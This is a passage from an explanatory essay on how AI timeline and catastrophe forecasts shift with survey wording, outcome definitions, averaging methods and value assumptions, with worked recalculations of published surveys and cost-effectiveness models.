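Measurements taken during that early part couldn't show what comes later, because that depends on how the equation behaves at levels of capability that AI hasn't reached. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the pattern could continue for ever without capability becoming infinite, though many people would see it as the start of an infinite curve. The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could become infinite if AI did the kinds of task in the benchmark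 with perfect reliability, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience.

Ord suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning. Companies can measure these times now, but not how far software is from its limits. A record of how far the times have fallen would show whether they are approaching a minimum.

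## What changes when a different outcome is measured?

A forecaster can change the answer without changing any input or equation, by choosing a different outcome variable. Surveys show this most clearly. If researchers randomly split a population into two groups and word a question differently for each, a large difference between the answers must come from the wording, because both groups know the same things about AI.

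### Every task or every job

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly divided respondents between two questions about human-level AI. One group of 1,714 forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Another 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Both definitions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

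| Combined forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years. In the year or so between the 2022 survey and this one, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The change of wording therefore made more difference to the dates than that year of AI progress did.

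In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) say they don't know why the two groups' forecasts differed. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw answers, which show the same conflict. Among respondents who named years, the median 50% point was 20 years away. Among those who gave probabilities, the median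 was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

Adamczewski pooled the forecasts for tasks and occupations and took the median instead of the mean, which gave a 50% date of 2073. One survey can support 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but has very little confidence that using the median is. Pooling makes sense if both questions describe the same event. If respondents saw a real difference between them, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski also found that the date for tasks had been reported far more widely than the date for occupations. He would prefer that people quote a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

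Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, also gave different forecasts when the outcome was defined differently. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 tournament described earlier, they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Fewer people answered the follow-up, and it offered no reward for accuracy, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

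### Four questions about extinction

Each respondent to the 2023 survey also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They then answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
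|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, as one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all causes, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. The doubling exaggerates this effect because people answer in round numbers. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% for all causes to 51% for loss of control, which was just enough to double the median.

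The figures for "extremely bad" outcomes are also hard to reconcile with the rest. That category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Both should raise the estimate, yet the mean was little more than half the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. It was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five options.

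Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by noting that all four medians are at least 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI, so the figure doesn't come from an unusually worried minority. These results support the claim that the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction, but not the common shorthand that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the figure, since some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

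AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Why the mean is three times the median

The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question about AI advances gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Reporting the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the headline risk.

The mean and median differ because most answers are low and a few are very high. If five people answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.4%. If the last person says 30% instead, the mean drops to 11.4% and the median stays at 5%. The median describes the typical respondent and doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are. The mean is the right estimate for a single decision if every respondent is equally likely to be right, as with the two risk scenarios in the discussion of Bates's survey. A reader who suspects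 that some of the very high answers were careless has a reason to give them less weight, but should also consider whether some of the zeros were careless.

Averaging is riskier with dates, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a date has no upper limit. In Adamczewski's tables, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation within 70 years. The mean answer was 784,000 years, which must be due to a few enormous answers. AI Impacts avoids this by averaging the probabilities for each year instead of the years themselves. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts seem to have a similarly extreme spread. When Cooke simulated averages from such distributions, they didn't always converge, so collecting more forecasts may not help.

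### One question, 241 language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same general question. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings.

| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
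| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Using the mean instead of the median makes little difference to the models' results, because they have no tail of very high answers, but it reverses how they compare with the researchers. The models' median risk estimate is twice the researchers', while their mean estimate is considerably lower.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' ranges. The models chose loss of control in 88% of answers when asked which of four causes was most likely.

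This agreement is poor evidence about the risk itself. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data, including published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If so, the 241 matching answers may be little more than one opinion repeated. The comparison with researchers is also inexact because Kauk's prompt, unlike the original question, listed the four causes with examples, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. Those examples may have raised the estimates. Kauk used only one English prompt and suggests varying the wording to test how stable the answers are.

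### From one in 20 to one in 15 million

The most extreme example of a format effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. It asked college graduates from the general public for the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people the odds of some other rare events, such as 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

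Because the institute changed two things at once, the result doesn't show whether the examples or the form of the answer mattered more. It also doesn't show which figure is closer to what people believe. Someone answering in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest sensible number, while someone who has just read about lightning may feel that the end of humanity must be much less likely than that.

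In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among experts and smaller still among superforecasters. Another participant agreed but pointed out that even a thousandfold drop would greatly change the estimates. Grace doubts that the AI researchers' 5% stands for a tiny number, because someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect had been observed only once. Her argument is a good reason to think respondents reported what they believed, but they might still have answered differently after reading about lightning.

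The choice of question can also affect the conclusion when a survey doesn't ask for probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with various statements. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a journalist could use the two figures to write opposite headlines.

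### The cut-off year, the disaster and the success rate

Everyone in the tournament forecast the same outcomes, so the differences between groups came from the forecasters. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general. The size of the gaps between groups depended on the cut-off year.

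| Median chance of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2030 are far apart, whereas for 2100 the 95% intervals around the two groups' medians overlap slightly. Later events haven't shown which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though both had underestimated AI progress.

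Two estimates can appear to agree or disagree only because they define the disaster differently. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1% is for a permanent loss of human power, whether or not people survive it. If people survived in half of those cases, the chance of extinction would be about 2.6%, close to the AI experts' 3%. The two estimates would still cover different periods, since Carlsmith's stops at 2070.

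For time horizons, the equivalent choice is the success rate. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, but its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is more than five times as long, or about two and a half doublings. At METR's two estimates of the doubling time, switching from 50% to 80% delays the date when the horizon reaches any given length by 10 to 16 months. Neither rate is very demanding. If the curve METR fits to its results held at the extremes, which its tasks can't test well, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. A 50% rate may be good enough when a programmer can check the work quickly and ask for another attempt, but not when an AI system works alone and one mistake could do serious harm.

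### Counting research instead of risk

Funders who want to reduce AI risk can't observe how much risk a grant removes, so some models measure an intermediate result, such as the research it produces. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published models of programmes that bring people into AI safety research, such as student courses and conference workshops. The models estimate how many quality-adjusted research years a programme produces per million dollars. Each is a year of research work, weighted for the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance.

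Suppose a student course produces 30 such years per million dollars and a workshop produces 10, so the course is three times as cost-effective by this measure. If a year of the research that follows the workshop removes five times as much risk as a year that follows the course, the workshop is about 1.7 times as cost-effective at reducing risk. The weights for relevance are supposed to capture that difference, so choosing them still requires a judgement about risk.

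Like Jones's risk function, a count of research leaves out the possibility that some safety work raises the risk. More of that work would count as progress even though it increased the risk. And if research has diminishing returns, doubling the years of research won't remove twice as much risk.

There is still a good case for the proxy. When two programmes lead similar people into similar work, the unknown amount of risk removed per research year cancels out of the comparison. Funders can also check part of the model by counting how many participants become researchers, but they can't check a model of extinction this way. As with the cost of alignment in Dickens's model, though, the amount that cancels still determines whether either programme is worth funding.

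### When is it legitimate to switch?

Modellers can have good reason to measure different outcomes, because different decisions depend on them. A ministry planning retraining needs to know when machines will be able to do particular jobs, so a forecast of when they will be able to do every task is of little use to it. A government worried that AI could be used to make authoritarian rule permanent should count such rule as a bad outcome even if everybody survives. Changing the outcome variable is legitimate when the decision calls for it and the modeller could have given that reason before seeing the results.

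When the outcome changes, the rest of the model has to change as well. In Jones's model, the cost of catastrophe is the value of all the lives lost, so the initial risk must be the probability that everyone dies, and the baseline puts the danger ten years away. But the survey medians of 5% and 10% that make Jones's range look conservative include disempowerment that people might survive, and they cover a century or have no time limit. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over 100 years, the first ten would contain about 0.5%. After the correction to Jones's costs, the baseline justifies spending only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Many people expect most of the risk to come early, but that is a further assumption that doesn't come from the survey.

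A modeller who has data on one outcome but needs to estimate another can make the conversion a separate step. Carlsmith does this in his final premise, which gives a 95% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can change that one figure, which lowers the overall estimate of existential catastrophe from 5.1% to 2.7%, without disputing anything about how AI systems behave.

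## How do value assumptions decide cost-effectiveness?

A funder who wants to compare AI safety with malaria prevention needs a common unit, such as lives saved per dollar. For work on a possible catastrophe, the usual calculation is

lives saved per dollar = (reduction in the chance of catastrophe × lives at stake) / cost.

The first factor can't exceed 1 and is tiny for any single project, while the second has no upper limit. If one modeller counts the 8 billion people alive today and another counts 10¹⁶ future people, their answers differ by a factor of more than a million, even if they agree completely about AI, safety research and costs.

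### A career worth $5.1 million a year

In 2026 a first-year university student who was choosing a career posted a calculator on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It estimates what one more AI safety researcher achieves. The student picked inputs meant to be sceptical, so that the result would be a floor:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
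2. Each doubling of cumulative research effort removes 5% of that risk.
3. A new graduate has 3.6 years to work before advanced AI arrives, and adds about 1.7 years of quality-adjusted research to a total of roughly 15,000.
4. 30% of this contribution would not have happened otherwise.
5. About 90 billion lives are at stake.

If these numbers are simply multiplied, the researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 53 million, which saves 1,700 lives on average. The best global health charities need roughly $4,000 to save a life, so this is worth $6.8 million. The student's calculator gives twice as much, $13.6 million. To match it, someone would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year to those charities. That figure allows for the chance that advanced AI would have saved the same people anyway, or killed them soon afterwards.

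Most of the 90 billion people have not been born. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. That gives an average of 50 more generations, or 165 billion people. A 50% chance that the catastrophe is permanent halves this, and adding the 8 billion people alive today brings the total to about 90 billion. Counting only people alive now would cut the result to about $450,000 a year.

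The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. One of its members pointed out that the group's estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that a forecast of advanced AI dated January 2026 in the post was from January 2023. The student added a correction in May, admitting they didn't know where the 0.75% had come from and warning that other numbers were probably wrong too. But the student still endorsed the post as showing that even sceptical assumptions imply a very high floor.

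A 33-fold error did not change the conclusion, partly because it made the result too low. The result is proportional to the chance of catastrophe, so the correct figure would raise it to about $170 million a year, which still supports a claim that the career is worth "at least" a certain amount. An error in the other direction would also have mattered little, because the career would be worth no more than a donation of $50,000 a year only if the chance of catastrophe were below about 0.0075%, a fiftieth of the superforecasters' 0.38%. The student called this probability the most important input, but almost any published estimate of it would have led to the same conclusion.

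This floor is no more reliable than its least certain input, though, which is the 5% per doubling. The figure came from a forum comment, and the student acknowledged that nobody has measured it. Like Jones's risk function, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm. One reader considered this its biggest omission and believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development. The 90 billion lives multiply harm as well as benefit, so if the researcher raised the risk by as much as they lower it in the model, the career would do as much harm as donating $5.1 million a year does good.

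The student suggested fixing this by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of effort lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This would cut the expected benefit by only a fifth. If help and harm were equally likely, the expected benefit would be zero. The reader doubted that adjusting inputs was the right response and advised against starting such a career without a theory of why earlier work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it.

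### Why persistent risk makes survival worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that many estimates of what is at stake are far too high. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by f × r, so the gain is

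f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk cancels. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it starts high or low.

| Risk in every century | Reduction from halving it this century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Value of the reduction, in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500 | 0.5 |

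Suppose a modeller accepts the 20% risk for this century but assumes that humanity, if it survives, will last a million years, or 10,000 centuries. The 10-point reduction then appears to be worth 1,000 centuries. If the 20% risk continues in later centuries, the reduction is worth 2,000 times less. Someone who expects high risk to persist should therefore put a lower value on each percentage point removed today, because the people saved will probably die in a later catastrophe.

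The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when new technology makes extinction unusually likely, and that the risk will fall sharply once humanity learns to manage it. Thorstad's formula for this case adds the value of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the chance of getting there. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

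| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula give 16.) The value is high only if the perils end soon and the later risk is very low.

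Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown either condition to hold. One argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more and more on safety. Thorstad objects that in this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology, including technology meant for safety. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also direct one at Earth. The argument also depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, which they often don't. However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the time of perils by managing the other risks. That is probably the most important version of the hypothesis for estimating the value of AI safety work.

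The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, defends the large numbers and cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that academic critics such as Thorstad don't adequately consider uncertainty about which model is right. The table shows how much this matters. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and sees a 1% chance of two centuries of peril followed by a risk of 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.7 centuries on average instead of 0.1, and 94% of that value comes from the 1% scenario.

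This is correct if the goal is to maximise expected value, and it means that refuting the time of perils hypothesis would require near-certainty that it is false. But it makes the answer depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Another forum user pointed out that a modeller who counts improbable good futures must also count improbable bad ones, such as futures in which humans displace beings who would have lived better lives.

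### How long the effect lasts, and how many people benefit

Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. One estimate, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, concerns a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years. At their highest estimate of that risk, 2% per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

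Thorstad first adds the other ways humanity might die out. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. He then limits the programme's effect to the present century, since a policy adopted today is unlikely to make people safer thousands of years from now. This raises the cost to $250. His benchmark for global health charities is about $100, so the two changes together reverse the conclusion. The result depends as much on the total risk as on the programme itself. With the effect limited to this century, the programme beats the benchmark if the total risk is below 8% per century.

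Small changes in the chance of long-term survival can also hide enormous changes in risk. Nick Bostrom considered a future of 10¹⁶ people over a billion years and valued cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. For humanity to have even a one-millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, extinction risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put the current risk at 15% to 20%.

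Thorstad's third objection is about the size of the future population. William MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people living on Earth at any time for another 500 million years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. A constant risk of 20% per century reduces that to 40 billion. Falling birth rates could have a similar effect without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman.

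Space settlement could make the number far larger, but its speed is another guess. In Christian Tarsney's model, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on survival beats spending on global health if the extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. Thorstad assumes that each new colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, which slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to 0.145%.

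One critic of the paper replied that these are disputable assumptions about the future, not mistakes in moral mathematics. That seems fair, since Thorstad's own figures depend on a risk that stays at 20% and on birth rates that never recover. The objections also change the results of modest models much less than those of grand ones. The student's career model already included a risk of 2% per generation, or nearly 8% per century. Raising that risk to 20% per century leaves just under 40 billion lives at stake and lowers the result from $5.1 million a year to about $2 million. Assuming 30 billion future births instead gives about $1.3 million. Doubts about whether the research works affect the career model far more.

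### Leaving out the distant future

A modeller can avoid most of this dispute by counting only people who are alive today or will be soon. Shulman and Thornley take this approach in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They combine estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century. If the risk is the same every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that a government that valued those lives as it does in other safety policies would spend much more on preventing catastrophes than it does now, even if it gave future generations no weight. They also think voters would reject a policy based on the full value of the future, because it could demand extreme sacrifices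 for tiny reductions in risk.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities did a similar exercise for donors, counting only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years. Its benchmark is malaria nets, which save the equivalent of 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. A project to reduce existential risk is ten times as cost-effective if $1 billion lowers the risk by more than about 0.015 percentage points. Of the nine scenarios that the report doesn't class as implausible, the worst saves 13 years per $1,000 and the best saves 844. With the number of lives fixed, the comparison depends on the first factor in the formula, the change in risk, which researchers have some hope of studying.

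### A model whose answer changes sign

In 2023, Rethink Priorities also released a general cross-cause model, which uses Monte Carlo simulation to compare global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users can replace every input. Unlike the career model, it allows for failure and harm from the start. Under the default inputs, a very large project on AI misalignment has roughly a 97% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been.

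The model normally covers 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support. When users extend it to a long future, existential risk projects have by far the highest expected value, but a run of 150,000 draws can't show this reliably because the average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. It stabilizes only after billions of draws.

Suppose that when a project has an effect, it changes whether humanity survives in one case out of 1,000. Out of 150,000 draws, about 4,000 have an effect and about four of those change whether humanity survives, one of them probably for the worse. Each of the four adds or subtracts the value of an entire randomly drawn future, so the sign of the average depends on whether the largest of those values is added or subtracted.

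The size of that future depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Almost any chance of fast expansion, however small, makes the expected value extremely high. The model draws every input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that correlations between inputs could reverse the result. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, their expected value could be hugely negative.

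### What risk aversion does to the ranking

Many donors would rather be fairly sure of helping a few people than gamble on helping a huge number, so they don't want to maximise expected value. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates three kinds of risk aversion: to making no difference or doing harm, to acting on probabilities one doesn't trust, and to the worst states of the world. The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit and −3 at least 1,000 units of harm. They are comparable only within a column.

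| Project (and how long its effect counts) | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Averse to untrusted probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project (10,000 to 100,000 years) | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer existential risk project (10,000 to 100,000 years) | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky existential risk project (100 to 1,000 years) | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
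| Safer existential risk project (100 to 1,000 years) | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The project with the highest expected value comes last in two of the other three columns. The second column assumes a donor who would save 10 people for certain unless the alternative offered at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000. Someone maximising expected value would require only a 1% chance.

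The cross-cause model's defaults for AI, a 1.9% chance of success and a 0.8% chance of harm, show why such a mild preference has so large an effect. A simple rule that fits the donor's preference takes the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome and raises it to the power of 1.54. Success then gets the weight of a 0.2% chance and harm the weight of a 1.2% chance. This makes the project look worse than doing nothing, even though the harm is less than a third as large as the benefit. The less likely a success is, the larger the proportion by which the rule cuts its weight, while a small chance of harm is always multiplied by about one and a half. The rule therefore lowers the value of projects with a small chance of success the most.

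Whether donors should have this preference is a question about values. It makes sense for someone who cares about what their own money achieves. But a person threatened by a catastrophe has no reason to care who prevents it, and if every donor avoided projects that would probably fail, nobody would fund the few that succeed. A donor who instead wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, regardless of their own part in preventing them, would still rank the risky long-term project first.

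Cage-free campaigns for hens do well under every attitude, but this result also depends on a value assumption. Rethink Priorities puts a hen's capacity for welfare at 29% of a human's on average, if hens are sentient. In its study of the next few generations, lowering this figure to between 1% and 4% cuts the campaigns' benefit from 1,132 years of healthy life per $1,000 to 73.

### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

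The models so far estimate the value of reducing a risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), published before his paper on mitigation spending, Jones asks how much extinction risk society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), sets out two models.

In the first, running the AI for a year raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

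δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6. Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, which he describes as "completely made up". Society should then stop when v(c) reaches 10.

How soon v(c) reaches the limit of 10 depends on the curvature of the utility function, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, and v(c) rises by only 0.1 a year. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, v(c) reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer, and the acceptable risk is 4%. But if δ is 2% instead of 1%, the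 limit falls to 5, which v(c) already exceeds, and society shouldn't use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

Jones's second model has a single risk, at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
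|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption adds little, because utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, life at today's US consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. People would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of losing the 6 they have in order to reach 7. Ordinary growth would take them part of the way anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

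That limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving the death rate lowers the model's discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. This gain alone justifies a 25% risk, which is most of the 30% in the table.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The 91% depends heavily on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, he fixes the number of births and doubles the length of life, and the acceptable risk is at most 50%. His models also value extinction as the sum of the individual deaths, an assumption Chevalier questioned in the later paper. Treating extinction as worse than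 that would lower all these acceptable risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a wider set of scenarios for an AI takeover and also find that the result depends on whether utility has a ceiling. If it does, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to build the AI. That preference can reverse only if utility has no ceiling. They favour a γ above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support it, but they caution that a person's attitude to uneven consumption may be a poor guide to humanity's attitude to extinction.

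Some evidence could help determine γ. Jones adjusts every version of the model to give today's average American the same value of life, but the value for richer people depends on γ. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 6.7 years of consumption when γ is 1, and 13 when γ is 2. Economists can test these figures against the choices of people at different incomes today, but not at 55 times the American average, where most of the benefit of taking the risk arises in the logarithmic version.

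## Which tests show that assumptions drove the result?

Each recalculation in the earlier sections was meant to find the weak point of one model. Statisticians have general procedures for finding such points. Applying them to a model small enough to check by hand shows what each procedure can and can't find.

In this invented example, a government is considering an AI safety programme. It will fund the programme if it expects a cut of at least 0.5 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. The modeller calculates

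reduction = risk × reducible share × effectiveness.

| Input | Meaning | Range (uniform) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without the programme | 0.01% to 10% | 5% |
| Reducible share | Part of the risk that safety work could remove | 0 to 100% | 50% |
| Effectiveness | Part of the reducible risk that this programme removes | 0 to 100% | 50% |

The modeller draws the inputs independently, so the expected reduction is the product of their averages, 1.25 points. The government funds the programme, although nobody has measured anything.

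### Running the model before any data

A prior predictive check simulates data from a model's priors before the modeller looks at real data. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) illustrates it with a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several yes-or-no factors, each with the same weak prior on its effect. With two factors, the simulated share of "yes" outcomes could be almost anything, but with 15 it was usually close to 0 or 100%. Weak priors on the inputs had combined into a strong prior on the result. The toy model has a milder form of this problem. Its inputs are spread evenly, but half the draws give a reduction below 0.7 points out of a possible 10.

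The check is most useful when the modeller also simulates the decision. Suppose the government plans to try the programme's methods on two simulated AI escapes, and treats the success rate as a measure of effectiveness. With a uniform prior, k successes in n tests give an average effectiveness of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Even if both tests fail, the average is 25% and the expected reduction is 0.63 points. The government would still fund the programme, so no result of the trial could have changed its decision. The conclusion would have followed from almost any data, which is the first criterion for a settled answer.

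A trial with ten tests is only slightly better. It would lead to a refusal only if zero or one test succeeded. The prior makes all 11 possible results equally likely, so the chance of funding is 82% before the trial starts.

*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) sets a standard for the simulated data, which should include extreme but plausible cases and no completely implausible ones. This works well when people know what plausible data look like, but they seldom do for AI catastrophes. The check also examines only the priors the modeller chose, so it can't show whether another reasonable prior would have led to a refusal.

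### Comparing the prior with the posterior

Once there are data, the modeller can check how much they changed each input. If the programme succeeds in seven of ten tests, average effectiveness rises from 50% to 67% and its standard deviation falls from 29 to 13 percentage points. The distributions for risk and reducible share don't change. The expected reduction rises to 1.67 points, but the standard deviation is 1.5 points both before and after the trial, because most of the uncertainty came from the two inputs that the trial didn't address.

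Simulation-based calibration, a common software check, can fail to reveal that assumptions drove a result. A modeller draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks that the fitted model recovers the true values as often as it should. A posterior that merely repeats the prior passes this check. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found a case close to this in a model of how consistently an agent, such as a language model, maximises expected utility. Simulated choices gave a sharp estimate of the agent's consistency but barely narrowed the joint distribution of its beliefs and values, and the model still passed the calibration check.

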